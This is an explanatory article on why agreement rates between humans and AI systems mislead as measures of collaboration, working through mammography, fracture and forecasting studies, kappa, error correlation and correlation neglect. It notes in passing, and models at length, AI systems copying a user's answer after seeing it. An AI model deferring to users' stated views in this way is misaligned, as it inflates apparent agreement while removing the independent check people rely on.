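# Why agreement between human and AI is a misleading measure of collaboration quality

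## What does agreement between a human and an AI measure?

In the simplest form of human-AI collaboration on judgements, a person and an AI system both answer the same case, and at some point one answer goes on record. For example, a radiologist and an image-reading program might assess the same mammogram, or a doctor and a chatbot might each propose a treatment. The agreement rate is the share of cases on which the two answers match. It is easy to count, and hospitals, companies and researchers often present a high rate as a sign that the collaboration works. But the rate alone does not distinguish between answers that match because both are right, because both are wrong in the same way, or because one party took its answer from the other.

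In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists read the mammograms of 500 women, half of whom had cancer. They read them first without help and then, after a month's break, with an AI system that highlighted suspicious regions and gave risk scores. The four consultants, the most senior readers, agreed with the AI on 84.1% of readings, a typical figure that looks like success.

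Goh and colleagues also knew which women had cancer, so their readings can be checked for accuracy as well as agreement. The consultants and the AI disagreed on 319 of 2,000 readings. The AI was right in 174 of these and the consultant in 145, and in 157 of the 174 the consultant had missed a cancer that the AI flagged. (The counts fit the session with AI help, because only those readings give the AI the same detection rate, 79.6%, against all three grades of radiologist.) With the AI's help, the consultants flagged 70.5% of cancers and cleared 97% of the women without cancer, which works out at about 325 wrong readings. The AI disagreed with 174 of those, so the consultant and the AI were wrong together on about 150, or roughly one in eleven of the readings on which they agreed.

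### The terms

Ground truth is the correct answer to a case, established independently of the human and the AI under assessment. In Singapore it came from biopsies, or from two years of follow-up without a cancer diagnosis. Medical regulators call this a reference standard. The FDA oversees medical devices in the US, and its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines the standard as the best available method for telling whether a condition is present. It also requires that the standard not use the result of the test under evaluation. Not every study meets this requirement. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study of cat and dog X-rays in which the ground truth was the majority opinion of the radiologists and the AI itself, so the AI was scored partly against its own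 answers.

A blind answer is one that the human or the AI gives before seeing the other's answer. In the study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, for example, radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, but could see them later at the meeting that settled doubtful cases. The final decision is the answer recorded after the human and the AI have been in contact.

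A person who answers before seeing the AI's answer may then learn something before making a final decision, or may copy. Copying means giving the other party's answer because they gave it, without new evidence about the case. A radiologist who looks again at a region the AI highlighted and finds a mass has new evidence, but one who changes the verdict because the AI's risk score was high has copied. AI systems can also copy when they see the user's opinion before answering.

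Augmentation means that the human with AI performs better than the human alone. Complementarity, sometimes called synergy, means that the human with AI performs better than either alone. The Singapore consultants were right on 82.3% of readings without the AI and 83.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone was right on about 85%, a figure calculated from the same counts. With an agreement rate of 84.1%, the collaboration achieved augmentation at best and no complementarity.

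Which agreement rate someone reports partly determines what agreement can show about whether two judges do better together than apart.

### Three quantities with one name

Most measurements of agreement between a human and an AI that answered without seeing each other's answers come from studies of diagnostic accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Versus Musculoskeletal Radiologists* (Ferreira Branco, Botti and colleagues, 2026) used 701 X-ray examinations of injured feet and ankles from an emergency department in Geneva. Radiologists had already reported on them during routine work, and fracture-detection software later analysed the anonymised images without access to the reports. Since neither influenced the other, a match will usually mean that a fracture was clearly visible or clearly absent, but it can also mean that overlapping bones hid a fracture from both.

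Experimenters who study how people use AI advice more often report the agreement fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) had 249 people answer multiple-choice logic questions, see an AI's suggestion, and then keep or change their answer. The agreement fraction is usually reported with the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer.

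Both fractions measure reliance, which is a person's behaviour in following or overriding advice, rather than trust, which is an attitude. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) used them because people's reports of their own trust may be a poor guide to what they do, and treated switching as the stricter measure. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that agreement, the looser measure, does not separate people whose own judgement already matched the AI's from people who followed it. Someone whose own answers match the AI's on seven questions out of ten has an agreement fraction of 0.7 before seeing any advice.

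Both fractions can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, which is a large part of their appeal. In the experiment behind *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an AI assistant argued that a proposed budget was too high, and participants who switched from approving it to rejecting it counted as having followed the advice, whether or not the budget was actually too high.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, eight of which report the agreement fraction. The measure is probably more common than that, because the review excluded studies that measured reliance only through figures such as accuracy, agreement or switching. Raees and Papangelis object that the agreement fraction doesn't capture whether reliance was appropriate. It rises both when over-reliance (following wrong advice) increases, which is harmful, and when under-reliance (rejecting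 correct advice) decreases, which is beneficial.

Agreement with an AI can stay almost the same while accuracy falls sharply, as it did for some participants in a study by He and colleagues. Partway through the study, some participants took a tutorial that gave them correct answers and explained their mistakes. Among those who had underestimated their own scores, the agreement fraction was 0.68 before the tutorial and 0.70 after it, but accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On questions where they first disagreed with the AI, their accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.44. Some of the decline may be regression to the mean, since people who underestimate their score on a set of questions tend to be people who happened to do well on it.

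Researchers also disagree about whether a high agreement fraction is desirable. The 2020 experiment treated it as a sign of trust. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave participants advice from several AIs at once. Across three tasks, the agreement fraction was 0.91 to 0.97 when the AIs agreed with each other and 0.67 to 0.73 when they disagreed. The paper interprets the higher figures as evidence of conformity pressure and over-reliance.

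Outside the laboratory, people make the same comparison wherever staff review an AI's proposals. In Utah, an AI system from Doctronic recommends whether to renew patients' prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew over the first five months of the pilot. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review.

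Another kind of agreement is between the AI's output and human answers, which serve as the answer key. In July 2025 Doctronic released a study of urgent-care telehealth cases in which the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's 99% of the time. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, which announced the pilot the following January. Developers use this kind of agreement to train systems on examples that people have labelled, and then to validate them. Hospitals use it to monitor systems they have bought. In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, comparing AI results with radiologists' reports was fairly common because it is relatively simple.

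An AI graded on its agreement with a human loses credit whenever it is right and the human is wrong. The FDA guidance describes the same problem for diagnostic tests in general. If a new test is better than the method it is compared with, agreement will be poor, and no statistical technique can distinguish this from a case where the new test is bad. High agreement can also mislead. In the guidance's invented example, two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong on seven of those 211. The FDA therefore recommends measures of agreement only where no reference standard exists and nobody can construct one.

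All three rates are popular largely because they are quick to obtain. A hospital that wanted ground truth as good as Singapore's for mammograms taken today would have to wait two years for some of it, but it could have an agreement rate the same afternoon. Some tasks have no ground truth, and agreement is more worth considering for those.

### Cohen's kappa

Any agreement rate has a further problem when one answer is much commoner than the other, because two careless judges who nearly always say "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement to expect by chance, $p_e$, if each judge kept giving each answer as often as before but without regard to the case:

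$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) provides the numbers for an example with two human readers in place of a human and an AI. In the English screening programme, two readers independently decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. For women who had attended screening before, the decisions were as follows.

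| | Second reader: recall | Second reader: no recall | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reader: recall | 7,488 | 4,820 | 12,308 |
| First reader: no recall | 3,900 | 299,187 | 303,087 |
| Total | 11,388 | 304,007 | 315,395 |

The readers agreed on 7,488 + 299,187 women, so $p_o$ is 0.972. The first reader recalled 3.90% of women and the second 3.61%. By chance alone, both would recall 0.0390 × 0.0361 = 0.0014 of the women and neither would recall 0.9610 × 0.9639 = 0.9263, so $p_e$ is 0.928. Kappa is then (0.972 − 0.928) / (1 − 0.928), or about 0.62 with unrounded figures, which means that the 97% agreement rate is about 62% of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

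Kappa can also mislead, because it can be higher in a group where readers agree less often. Among women in this group who turned out to have cancer, the readers agreed 90.2% of the time and kappa was 0.80. Among the women without cancer, they agreed 97.4% of the time, but kappa was only 0.51 because recalls were so rare. Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening, and for comparing groups in which the condition is not equally common.

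Even where those conditions hold, kappa corrects only for chance. Yet studies of AI report it as a favourable result in itself. *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion* describes kappas of 0.71 and 0.74 between an AI model and two senior radiologists as "high agreement" on whether rectal tumours have spread into nearby veins. Goh and colleagues count better agreement among radiologists as a benefit of the AI. The consultants' kappa with one another rose from 0.66 to 0.71, though this could be due to chance. If the rise is real, the consultants may have been reading more accurately, or they may all have been relying on the same software.

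Kappa does not measure who is right when a human and an AI disagree. In the Geneva fracture study, kappa between the software and the radiologists was 0.65, which Ferreira Branco and colleagues call substantial, in line with a common verbal scale. Against ground truth, the radiologists were right on 90.3% of examinations and the software on 79.0%. The published counts imply that the two agreed on about 83% of examinations, almost the same rate as in Singapore. But the software was right in only about 20 of the roughly 120 disagreements in Geneva, while the AI in Singapore was right in more than half. The Singapore consultants had also seen the AI's output before they answered, and the Geneva radiologists had not. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa captures that difference, and a program that simply returned the radiologist's own answer on every X-ray would reach a kappa of 1.

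## How can agreement rise while the AI contributes less?

A program that repeats the radiologist's answer on every X-ray always agrees with the radiologist but adds nothing, and anyone who used it would soon notice. Partial copying is harder to spot because the program still gives its own answer on many cases and may be as accurate as ever.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a human and an AI each answer the same 100 yes/no cases, and each gets 80 right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is right on 80% of the 80 cases the human gets right and 80% of the 20 the human gets wrong. Then both are right on 64 cases, only the AI is right on 16, only the human is right on 16, and both are wrong on 4.

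With only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match, so the pair agrees on 64 + 4 = 68 cases. The ceiling is the share of cases where at least one of the two is right, here 96%. The pair can't do better than this by choosing between their answers, because both are wrong on the other four cases. The catch rate is the share of the human's errors where the AI is right, here 16 out of 20, or 80%.

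Now let the AI see the human's answer first and copy it on some cases. The copying rate, $c$, is the share of cases on which the AI repeats the human's answer instead of giving its own. Assume for now that copying strikes cases at random. On the copied cases both are right 80% of the time and both are wrong 20% of the time. On the rest, the original proportions hold. Adding the two groups gives:

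$$\text{both right} = 80c + 64(1-c) = 64 + 16c$$

$$\text{both wrong} = 20c + 4(1-c) = 4 + 16c$$

$$\text{only the human right} = \text{only the AI right} = 16(1-c)$$

The three measures, in per cent, follow directly:

$$\text{agreement} = 68 + 32c \qquad \text{ceiling} = 96 - 16c \qquad \text{catch rate} = 80(1-c)$$

| | No copying (c = 0) | Copying on half the cases (c = 0.5) | Copying on every case (c = 1) |
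| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| Only the human right | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Ceiling | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% | 0% |

When the AI copies the human on half the cases, agreement climbs to 84%, about the rate at which the Singapore consultants agreed with their software, and the catch rate halves. The AI's accuracy stays at 80% because the answers it copies are as accurate as the ones they replace. A hospital that tracked both agreement and accuracy would therefore see agreement improve and accuracy hold steady. Its staff might well be pleased too, because the AI would wrongly contradict them less often. The false-alarm rate, the share of the human's correct answers on which the AI gives a wrong answer, falls from 20% to 10%.

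The same trade-off appears whatever makes the errors overlap. On yes/no questions, if both accuracies stay fixed, each additional case that both get wrong must come with an additional case that both get right. These two cases replace one that only the human got right and one that only the AI got right. The human and AI then agree on two more cases, but there is also one more case that neither gets right, so agreement rises by two points for every point the ceiling falls.

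Agreement can also fall while the amount the AI could contribute rises. If the human and the AI never erred on the same case, both would be right on 60 of the 100 cases and exactly one would be right on the other 40. Agreement would be only 60%, the lowest possible for two parties with 80% accuracy, and the ceiling on the team's accuracy would be 100%. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an experimental study of human-AI teams, describes the ideal team in similar terms, as one whose mistakes overlap as little as possible.

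### Relaxing the assumptions

The AI's accuracy holds steady only because the human is equally accurate. Another AI might be right on 70 cases by itself, again with independent errors. If it copies the human on half the cases, its accuracy rises from 70% to 75% and agreement rises from 62% to 81%, but the ceiling falls from 94% to 87%. A developer who tested this AI while it could see the users' answers would record an improvement on both of the usual measures. If an AI is right on 90 cases by itself, copying half the time lowers its accuracy to 85%. An accuracy test would detect that drop, but it wouldn't distinguish copying from an ordinary decline in quality.

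Copying also need not be random. If the AI copied only on the 20 cases it would otherwise get wrong, agreement would again be 84%, but the ceiling would stay at 96% and the AI's accuracy would rise to match it. To do this, the AI would have to identify which of its own answers were wrong. An AI that defers to the human when its confidence is low probably falls between this case and random copying, depending on how well its confidence predicts its errors.

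An AI's accuracy can be a poor guide to its contribution even when the AI isn't copying anyone. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that an AI can raise its benchmark score by getting better at things its user already knows. They give the example of a system that summarises an X-ray, which could be valuable to a non-expert but almost useless to an expert looking at the same X-ray.

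### Kappa and error correlation

Cohen's kappa does not reveal the loss. Suppose that "yes" is correct for half of the 100 cases and that both parties err equally often in each direction. Each then answers "yes" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5. With no copying, kappa is (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.36. When the AI copies on half the cases, kappa rises to (0.84 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.68. On the usual verbal scale, agreement has gone from "fair" to "substantial".

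The trouble is that kappa's chance level is for judges who ignore the case. Two competent judges will agree more often than that without any contact, simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, ran into this problem when they wanted to know whether image-recognition networks make the same mistakes as people. They recoded every answer as right or wrong and worked out how often two observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would match if their errors were independent:

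$$p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If both are 80% accurate, this is 0.68, the agreement rate in the example before any copying. If both are 95% accurate, it rises to 0.905, which is why *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a later study of vision models, concludes that raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues then calculated kappa on the right/wrong codes, using this figure as the chance level, and called the result error consistency. In the 100-case example it is (0.68 + 0.32c − 0.68) / 0.32, which equals the copying rate, $c$. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove that error consistency equals the copying rate whenever two parties are equally accurate and one copies the other on a random share of cases and otherwise errs independently.

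If the human and the AI differ in accuracy, error consistency equals the copying rate multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. For the AI that is right on 70 cases by itself and copies half the time, error consistency is 0.46 instead of 0.5. The estimate is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. Unlike ordinary kappa, error consistency also requires ground truth.

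A closely related quantity works for any pair of accuracies. Code each party's answer on each case as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error correlation, $r$, is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of codes. If the parties' error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses this identity in its analysis of human-AI teams. The first term is the share of cases where both would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is the excess due to overlap. In the example, both error rates are 0.2, so the identity gives 0.04 + 0.16r. The share where both are wrong was 0.04 + 0.16c, so here the error correlation r equals the copying rate c.

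Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi applied the same decomposition to human-machine pairs in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003). They studied software that marked suspicious features on mammograms for a radiologist to examine. They wrote the probability that the software and the radiologist would both miss a cancer's features as the product of their separate miss rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the two tend to fail on the same mammograms.

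### Overlap without copying

Errors can be positively correlated even when no one has copied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that voters who heard the same misleading witness will tend to make the same mistake, even in a secret ballot, where no vote can influence another. Shared methods and concepts have a similar effect.

In the Geneva fracture study, the radiologists and the software answered without seeing each other's answers. The radiologists were wrong on about 68 examinations. Given its overall accuracy, the software would have caught about 54 of these errors if the two had erred independently, but it caught only about 20. The correlation between their errors works out to roughly 0.4, presumably because the same fractures were hard for both to detect.

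A Swedish study shows how much the overlap between human and AI errors can vary between products. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three programs on 3,902 head scans that radiologists at a Stockholm hospital had already reported. Of these scans, 176 showed bleeding inside the skull, and the on-call radiologist had missed 24 of the 176. One program, whose maker asked to stay anonymous, found 64% of all the bleeds but only 3 of the 24 that the radiologist missed. If its errors had been independent of the radiologist's, it would have found about 15. Aidoc's program found 90% of all the bleeds and 17 of the 24, when about 22 would be expected with independent errors. These detection rates are probably slightly too high, because the study could not count bleeds that every radiologist and every program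 missed.

Järlevi and colleagues also estimated what share of bleeds the on-call radiologist could find with each program's help, assuming the radiologist correctly dismissed all of the program's false alarms. The radiologist alone found 86.4% of bleeds. The anonymous program would raise this to 88.1%, and Aidoc's to 96.0%. Like the ceiling, these figures assume perfect choices whenever the program and the radiologist differ, except that they leave the radiologist's own false alarms in place. Aidoc's program also agreed more with the radiologist, with a kappa of 0.81 against 0.59 for the anonymous program. Because Aidoc's program was much more accurate, the program with the higher agreement was also the more useful one in this comparison.

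Errors in numerical forecasts have a size and a direction, and the correlation between human and AI errors can be far higher. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. The error correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments.

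Strigini and colleagues asked whether a designer should ever accept a machine that is worse on its own if its errors overlap less with the user's. In the 100-case example, the answer can be yes. An independent AI with 70% accuracy gives a ceiling of 94%, whereas an AI with 80% accuracy that copies half the time gives 88%.

Byun and Wilder found a small real example of a less accurate model improving the combined human and AI forecast. When they prompted the model to reason as a contrarian about the survey experiments, its mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But the correlation between its errors and the humans' fell from 0.22 to −0.34, and the error of the combined forecast fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049. The gain was slight because the human forecasts were already much better than the model's. None of the other prompts they tried made the correlation negative on either set of forecasts.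 *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* also reports smaller gains from AI assistance on the task where the AI's errors were most correlated with people's.

### Choosing between two answers

A pair reaches its ceiling only if someone picks the right answer every time the two differ. That someone might be the human, who reconsiders after seeing the AI's answer, or a third person. Let $s$ be the share of disagreements on which the final decision is right, and assume that the pair keeps any answer on which both agree. The final decision is then right on all the cases where both are right, plus a share $s$ of the $32(1-c)$ cases on which they differ:

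$$\text{team accuracy} = 64 + 16c + 32s(1-c)$$

| Share of disagreements settled correctly (s) | No copying (c = 0) | Copying on half the cases (c = 0.5) | Copying on every case (c = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 88% | 84% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 76% | 80% |

With good but imperfect choices, at $s$ = 0.75, more copying lowers team accuracy from 88% to 84% and then to 80%, which is what either party would score alone. At $s$ = 0.5, the team scores 80% whatever the copying rate. Tossing a coin over each disagreement gives this result, and so does always siding with the human or always siding with the AI. Independent errors help only if someone can choose correctly more than half the time. A person who chooses worse than chance is better off with an AI that copies, because copying leaves fewer disagreements to get wrong.

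When the human and the AI are not equally accurate, settling half of their disagreements correctly is not enough to beat the better of the two. Guo and colleagues show that settling disagreements at random gives the average of the two accuracies, whatever the error correlation. For a human at 80% and an AI at 70%, that is 75%, which is less than the human achieves alone. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 38 of every 100 cases, and the human is right in 24 of those. The pair therefore has to settle more than 24 of the 38 correctly, or about 63%, to beat the human alone.

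The accuracy needed to settle disagreements well can be much higher in practice. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. The AI contradicted most of the radiologists in 86 instances, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. Anyone settling those disagreements would have needed to be right more than 88% of the time to do better than always siding with the radiologists.

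Following the more confident party, human or AI, can produce less accurate decisions than either would make alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for every fixed rule that turns their two probabilities into a yes or a no, including averaging them, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party. The proof assumes that both parties are calibrated, meaning that when one of them gives a probability of 70%, the event happens 70% of the time.

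Calibration describes all of each party's answers, but someone has to choose between the human's answer and the AI's only when they differ. Suppose an AI is 90% sure on each of 100 cases and right on 90 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the human disagrees with it on only the ten cases it got wrong, the AI's confidence is misleading in every case where someone has to choose.

Peng and colleagues argue that successful ways of combining judgements depend either on independence or on knowing how the parties behave jointly, for example from past cases that record both answers and the ground truth. If one party copies the other, their judgements are no longer independent. They allow one exception, for a party that is completely certain and, because it is calibrated, right. One party could then make all the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

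Byun and Wilder reach a compatible result for numerical forecasts by someone who doesn't know how accurate the AI is. If the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat informative and its errors are negatively correlated with the person's, some way of combining the forecasts is guaranteed to help. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is informative enough, or the person inaccurate enough, to offset the correlation.

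The formula for team accuracy also treats $s$ as constant, but it may change. Random copying would leave $s$ unchanged, because the remaining disagreements would be a representative sample of the original ones. If errors overlap because the evidence is poor, the remaining disagreements may be mostly cases where both parties have little evidence, as in the model used by Guo and colleagues. In that case, $s$ would fall as well.

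Whether a reviewer corrects a wrong answer may also depend on whether it came from an AI or a human. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision after a wrong first opinion when that opinion came from an AI rather than a human. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

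High agreement is attractive partly because settling disagreements takes work. When two readers disagree in breast screening, the case often goes to arbitration by other radiologists. The same paper cites the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which an AI replaced the second radiologist. The programme found about as many cancers as before, but arbitrations rose by 38%. In the 100-case example with an independent AI, 32 cases go to arbitration, and at $s$ = 0.75 the pair gets eight more cases right than either party would alone. If the AI copies half the time, arbitrations fall to 16 and the extra correct decisions fall to four, but a manager who counted only arbitrations would see just a 50% drop in work.

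## When does a second opinion add information?

A second opinion that copies the first adds no information. Amin and colleagues formalize this idea in their Bayesian model of human-AI collaboration, which covers estimates and probabilities as well as right-or-wrong answers like those in the 100-case example.

### The value of a signal

In the model, $Y$ is the truth that a person is trying to judge, $H$ is what the person knows about the case, and $A$ is what the AI outputs about it. A loss function scores errors, for example by squaring the difference between an estimate and the truth. The value of a signal $S$ is the most that anyone could reduce their expected loss by using it:

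$$v(S) = L_0 - L_S$$

Here $L_0$ is the expected loss of the best guess made without any information about the case, and $L_S$ is that of the best guess made with $S$. If a yes/no forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, $v(S)$ equals the mutual information between $S$ and $Y$, information theory's standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

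For someone who already has $H$, what counts is the marginal value of the AI's advice:

$$v(A \mid H) = v(A, H) - v(H)$$

If the AI copies the person, having both $A$ and $H$ is no better than having $H$ alone, so the AI's marginal value is zero however accurate its answers are. A benchmark that tests the AI by itself measures $v(A)$, which would match an expert's own score if the AI copied that expert perfectly. But $A$ also includes the AI's confidence. An AI that repeated a doctor's answer but reported low confidence whenever the patient's X-ray suggested a different one would still have some marginal value.

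Advice can also be more useful when combined with someone's own information than it is by itself. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. A flag from either one, considered alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag a patient, the chance is 83.1%.

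Now suppose the AI copies the doctor. Every patient the doctor flags then has two flags, but the chance of disease is still 6.5%. The patient's record looks the same whether or not the AI copied the doctor, so a reader can't tell from it whether the agreement is strong evidence or no evidence.

Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal value to standalone value can be any number from zero upwards. An AI's accuracy therefore doesn't determine its value as a second opinion.

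Measuring marginal value is hard because nobody has written down everything a doctor knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) instead uses people's recorded decisions in place of $H$ and estimates the maximum value an AI's predictions could add to them. The same calculation can be reversed to estimate how much human decisions could add to the AI's predictions.

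### Counting the same evidence twice

Most advice is neither a pure copy nor fully independent. Amin and colleagues treat the evidence about a case as a pool of separate cues, such as a test result or a shadow on a scan. The person has some of these cues and the AI has some. Information overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{cues that both have}}{\text{cues that the AI has}}$$

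A person who knew how their evidence overlapped with the AI's could adjust for it, and advice would then never increase their expected loss. But people often show correlation neglect, which means they treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own when it partly overlaps, and so count the shared cues twice.

Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error and some similar loss functions, the actual benefit of advice is its marginal value minus a penalty for misusing it. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person would do better without the AI.

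Let the truth $Y$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The person's signal $H$ is the truth plus a random error $\varepsilon$, which also has variance 1. Half of the variation in $H$ is noise, so the person's best estimate is $H/2$, with an expected squared error of 1/2. If an AI supplies a signal $A$ with an independent error of the same variance, the best estimate becomes $(H + A)/3$ and the expected squared error falls to 1/3.

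If the AI copies the person instead, $A = H$. A person who takes the copy for fresh evidence will still use $(H + A)/3$, which is now $2H/3$. The error of this estimate is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(Y + \varepsilon) - Y = -\tfrac{1}{3}Y + \tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon$$

and its expected square is 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9. The person would have done better to ignore the AI, which would have left the figure at 1/2. The person will also be overconfident, because someone who believes the signals are independent expects a squared error of only 1/3.

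Partial overlap falls between these cases. With these variances, the expected squared error under correlation neglect is $1/3 + 2\lambda/9$.

| Overlap (λ) | Average squared gap between the two signals | Error if the person allows for the overlap | Error with correlation neglect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

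In every row, the human and the AI would each have an error of 0.50 alone. As the overlap grows, their signals get closer, so they appear to agree more, but the error of the combined estimate rises. With correlation neglect, the AI's benefit is gone once the overlap reaches 0.75.

A pure copy does less damage on a yes/no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. Someone who leans towards "yes" and then hears a copied "yes" will still answer "yes", only with more confidence. The extra confidence matters if it changes what they do next. In the rare-disease example, a doctor who mistook the copied flag for an independent one would put the patient's chance of disease at 83.1% when it was really 6.5%, and might well start treatment.

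### Low, intermediate and high overlap

The effect of advice also depends on how good the AI is. Amin and colleagues measure this by precision, 1 divided by the variance of a signal's error. They compare the person alone, the AI alone, and a person who uses the AI but shows correlation neglect. If the truth and the person's error both have a variance of 1, as in the example, their formulas give the following pattern.

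When the overlap is below 1/2, even a weak AI helps, because more than half of its cues are new to the person. At an overlap of 0.45, the person using the AI outperforms either alone until the AI's precision reaches about 1.55 times the person's. Above that, the AI alone does best, because the person counts the shared cues twice, which makes the combined judgment less accurate than the AI's.

When the overlap is between 1/2 and 3/4, advice from a weak AI does harm. At an overlap of 0.67, the AI's advice helps only if the AI has at least 0.68 times the person's precision. Above about 1.10 times, the AI does better alone, so complementarity is possible only between those two ratios.

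Above 3/4, complementarity disappears. The person alone does best if the AI is less precise, and the AI alone does best otherwise. The upper boundary of 3/4 depends on the variances in the example, and it moves towards 1 as the person's own information improves relative to what everyone knew beforehand. The lower boundary stays at 1/2.

In this model, correlation neglect causes all of the harm and every case in which the AI does better alone. A person who correctly allowed for the overlap in evidence would always do at least as well as either the person or the AI alone. Amin and colleagues recommend training people to recognise shared evidence and AI systems to predict what people miss.

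They also argue that overlap may change little as AI systems improve. If a better AI draws its extra cues at random from the same pool, the share of those cues that the user already has stays roughly constant. But an AI that reads the user's answer before giving its own no longer draws at random, because that answer reflects the user's cues. Overlap would then rise even if the subject matter stayed the same.

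### Evidence of correlation neglect

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test with professionals. In it, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities for various conditions. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy was measured as agreement with the pooled opinion of five specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their own probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average they became no more accurate.

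Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best combination of the radiologists' and the AI's probabilities would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. The AI's advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists updated their beliefs. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 is full weight. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

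Giving the AI too little weight wastes good advice but can't explain why advice did harm, because someone who moves too small a distance in the right direction still ends up closer to the correct probability. Correlation neglect can move people in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist who has noticed a suspicious shadow puts the chance at 50%, and the AI, which has analysed the same image, puts it at 30%. If the radiologist treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, they would raise their own because 30% is above the usual 10%, and giving it full weight would take them to 79%. If they realised that the AI had rated the same shadow as less suspicious, they would probably lower their estimate instead.

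The radiologists' averages show this pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities with the AI than without it, whereas a person who used both sources correctly would have reported lower ones.

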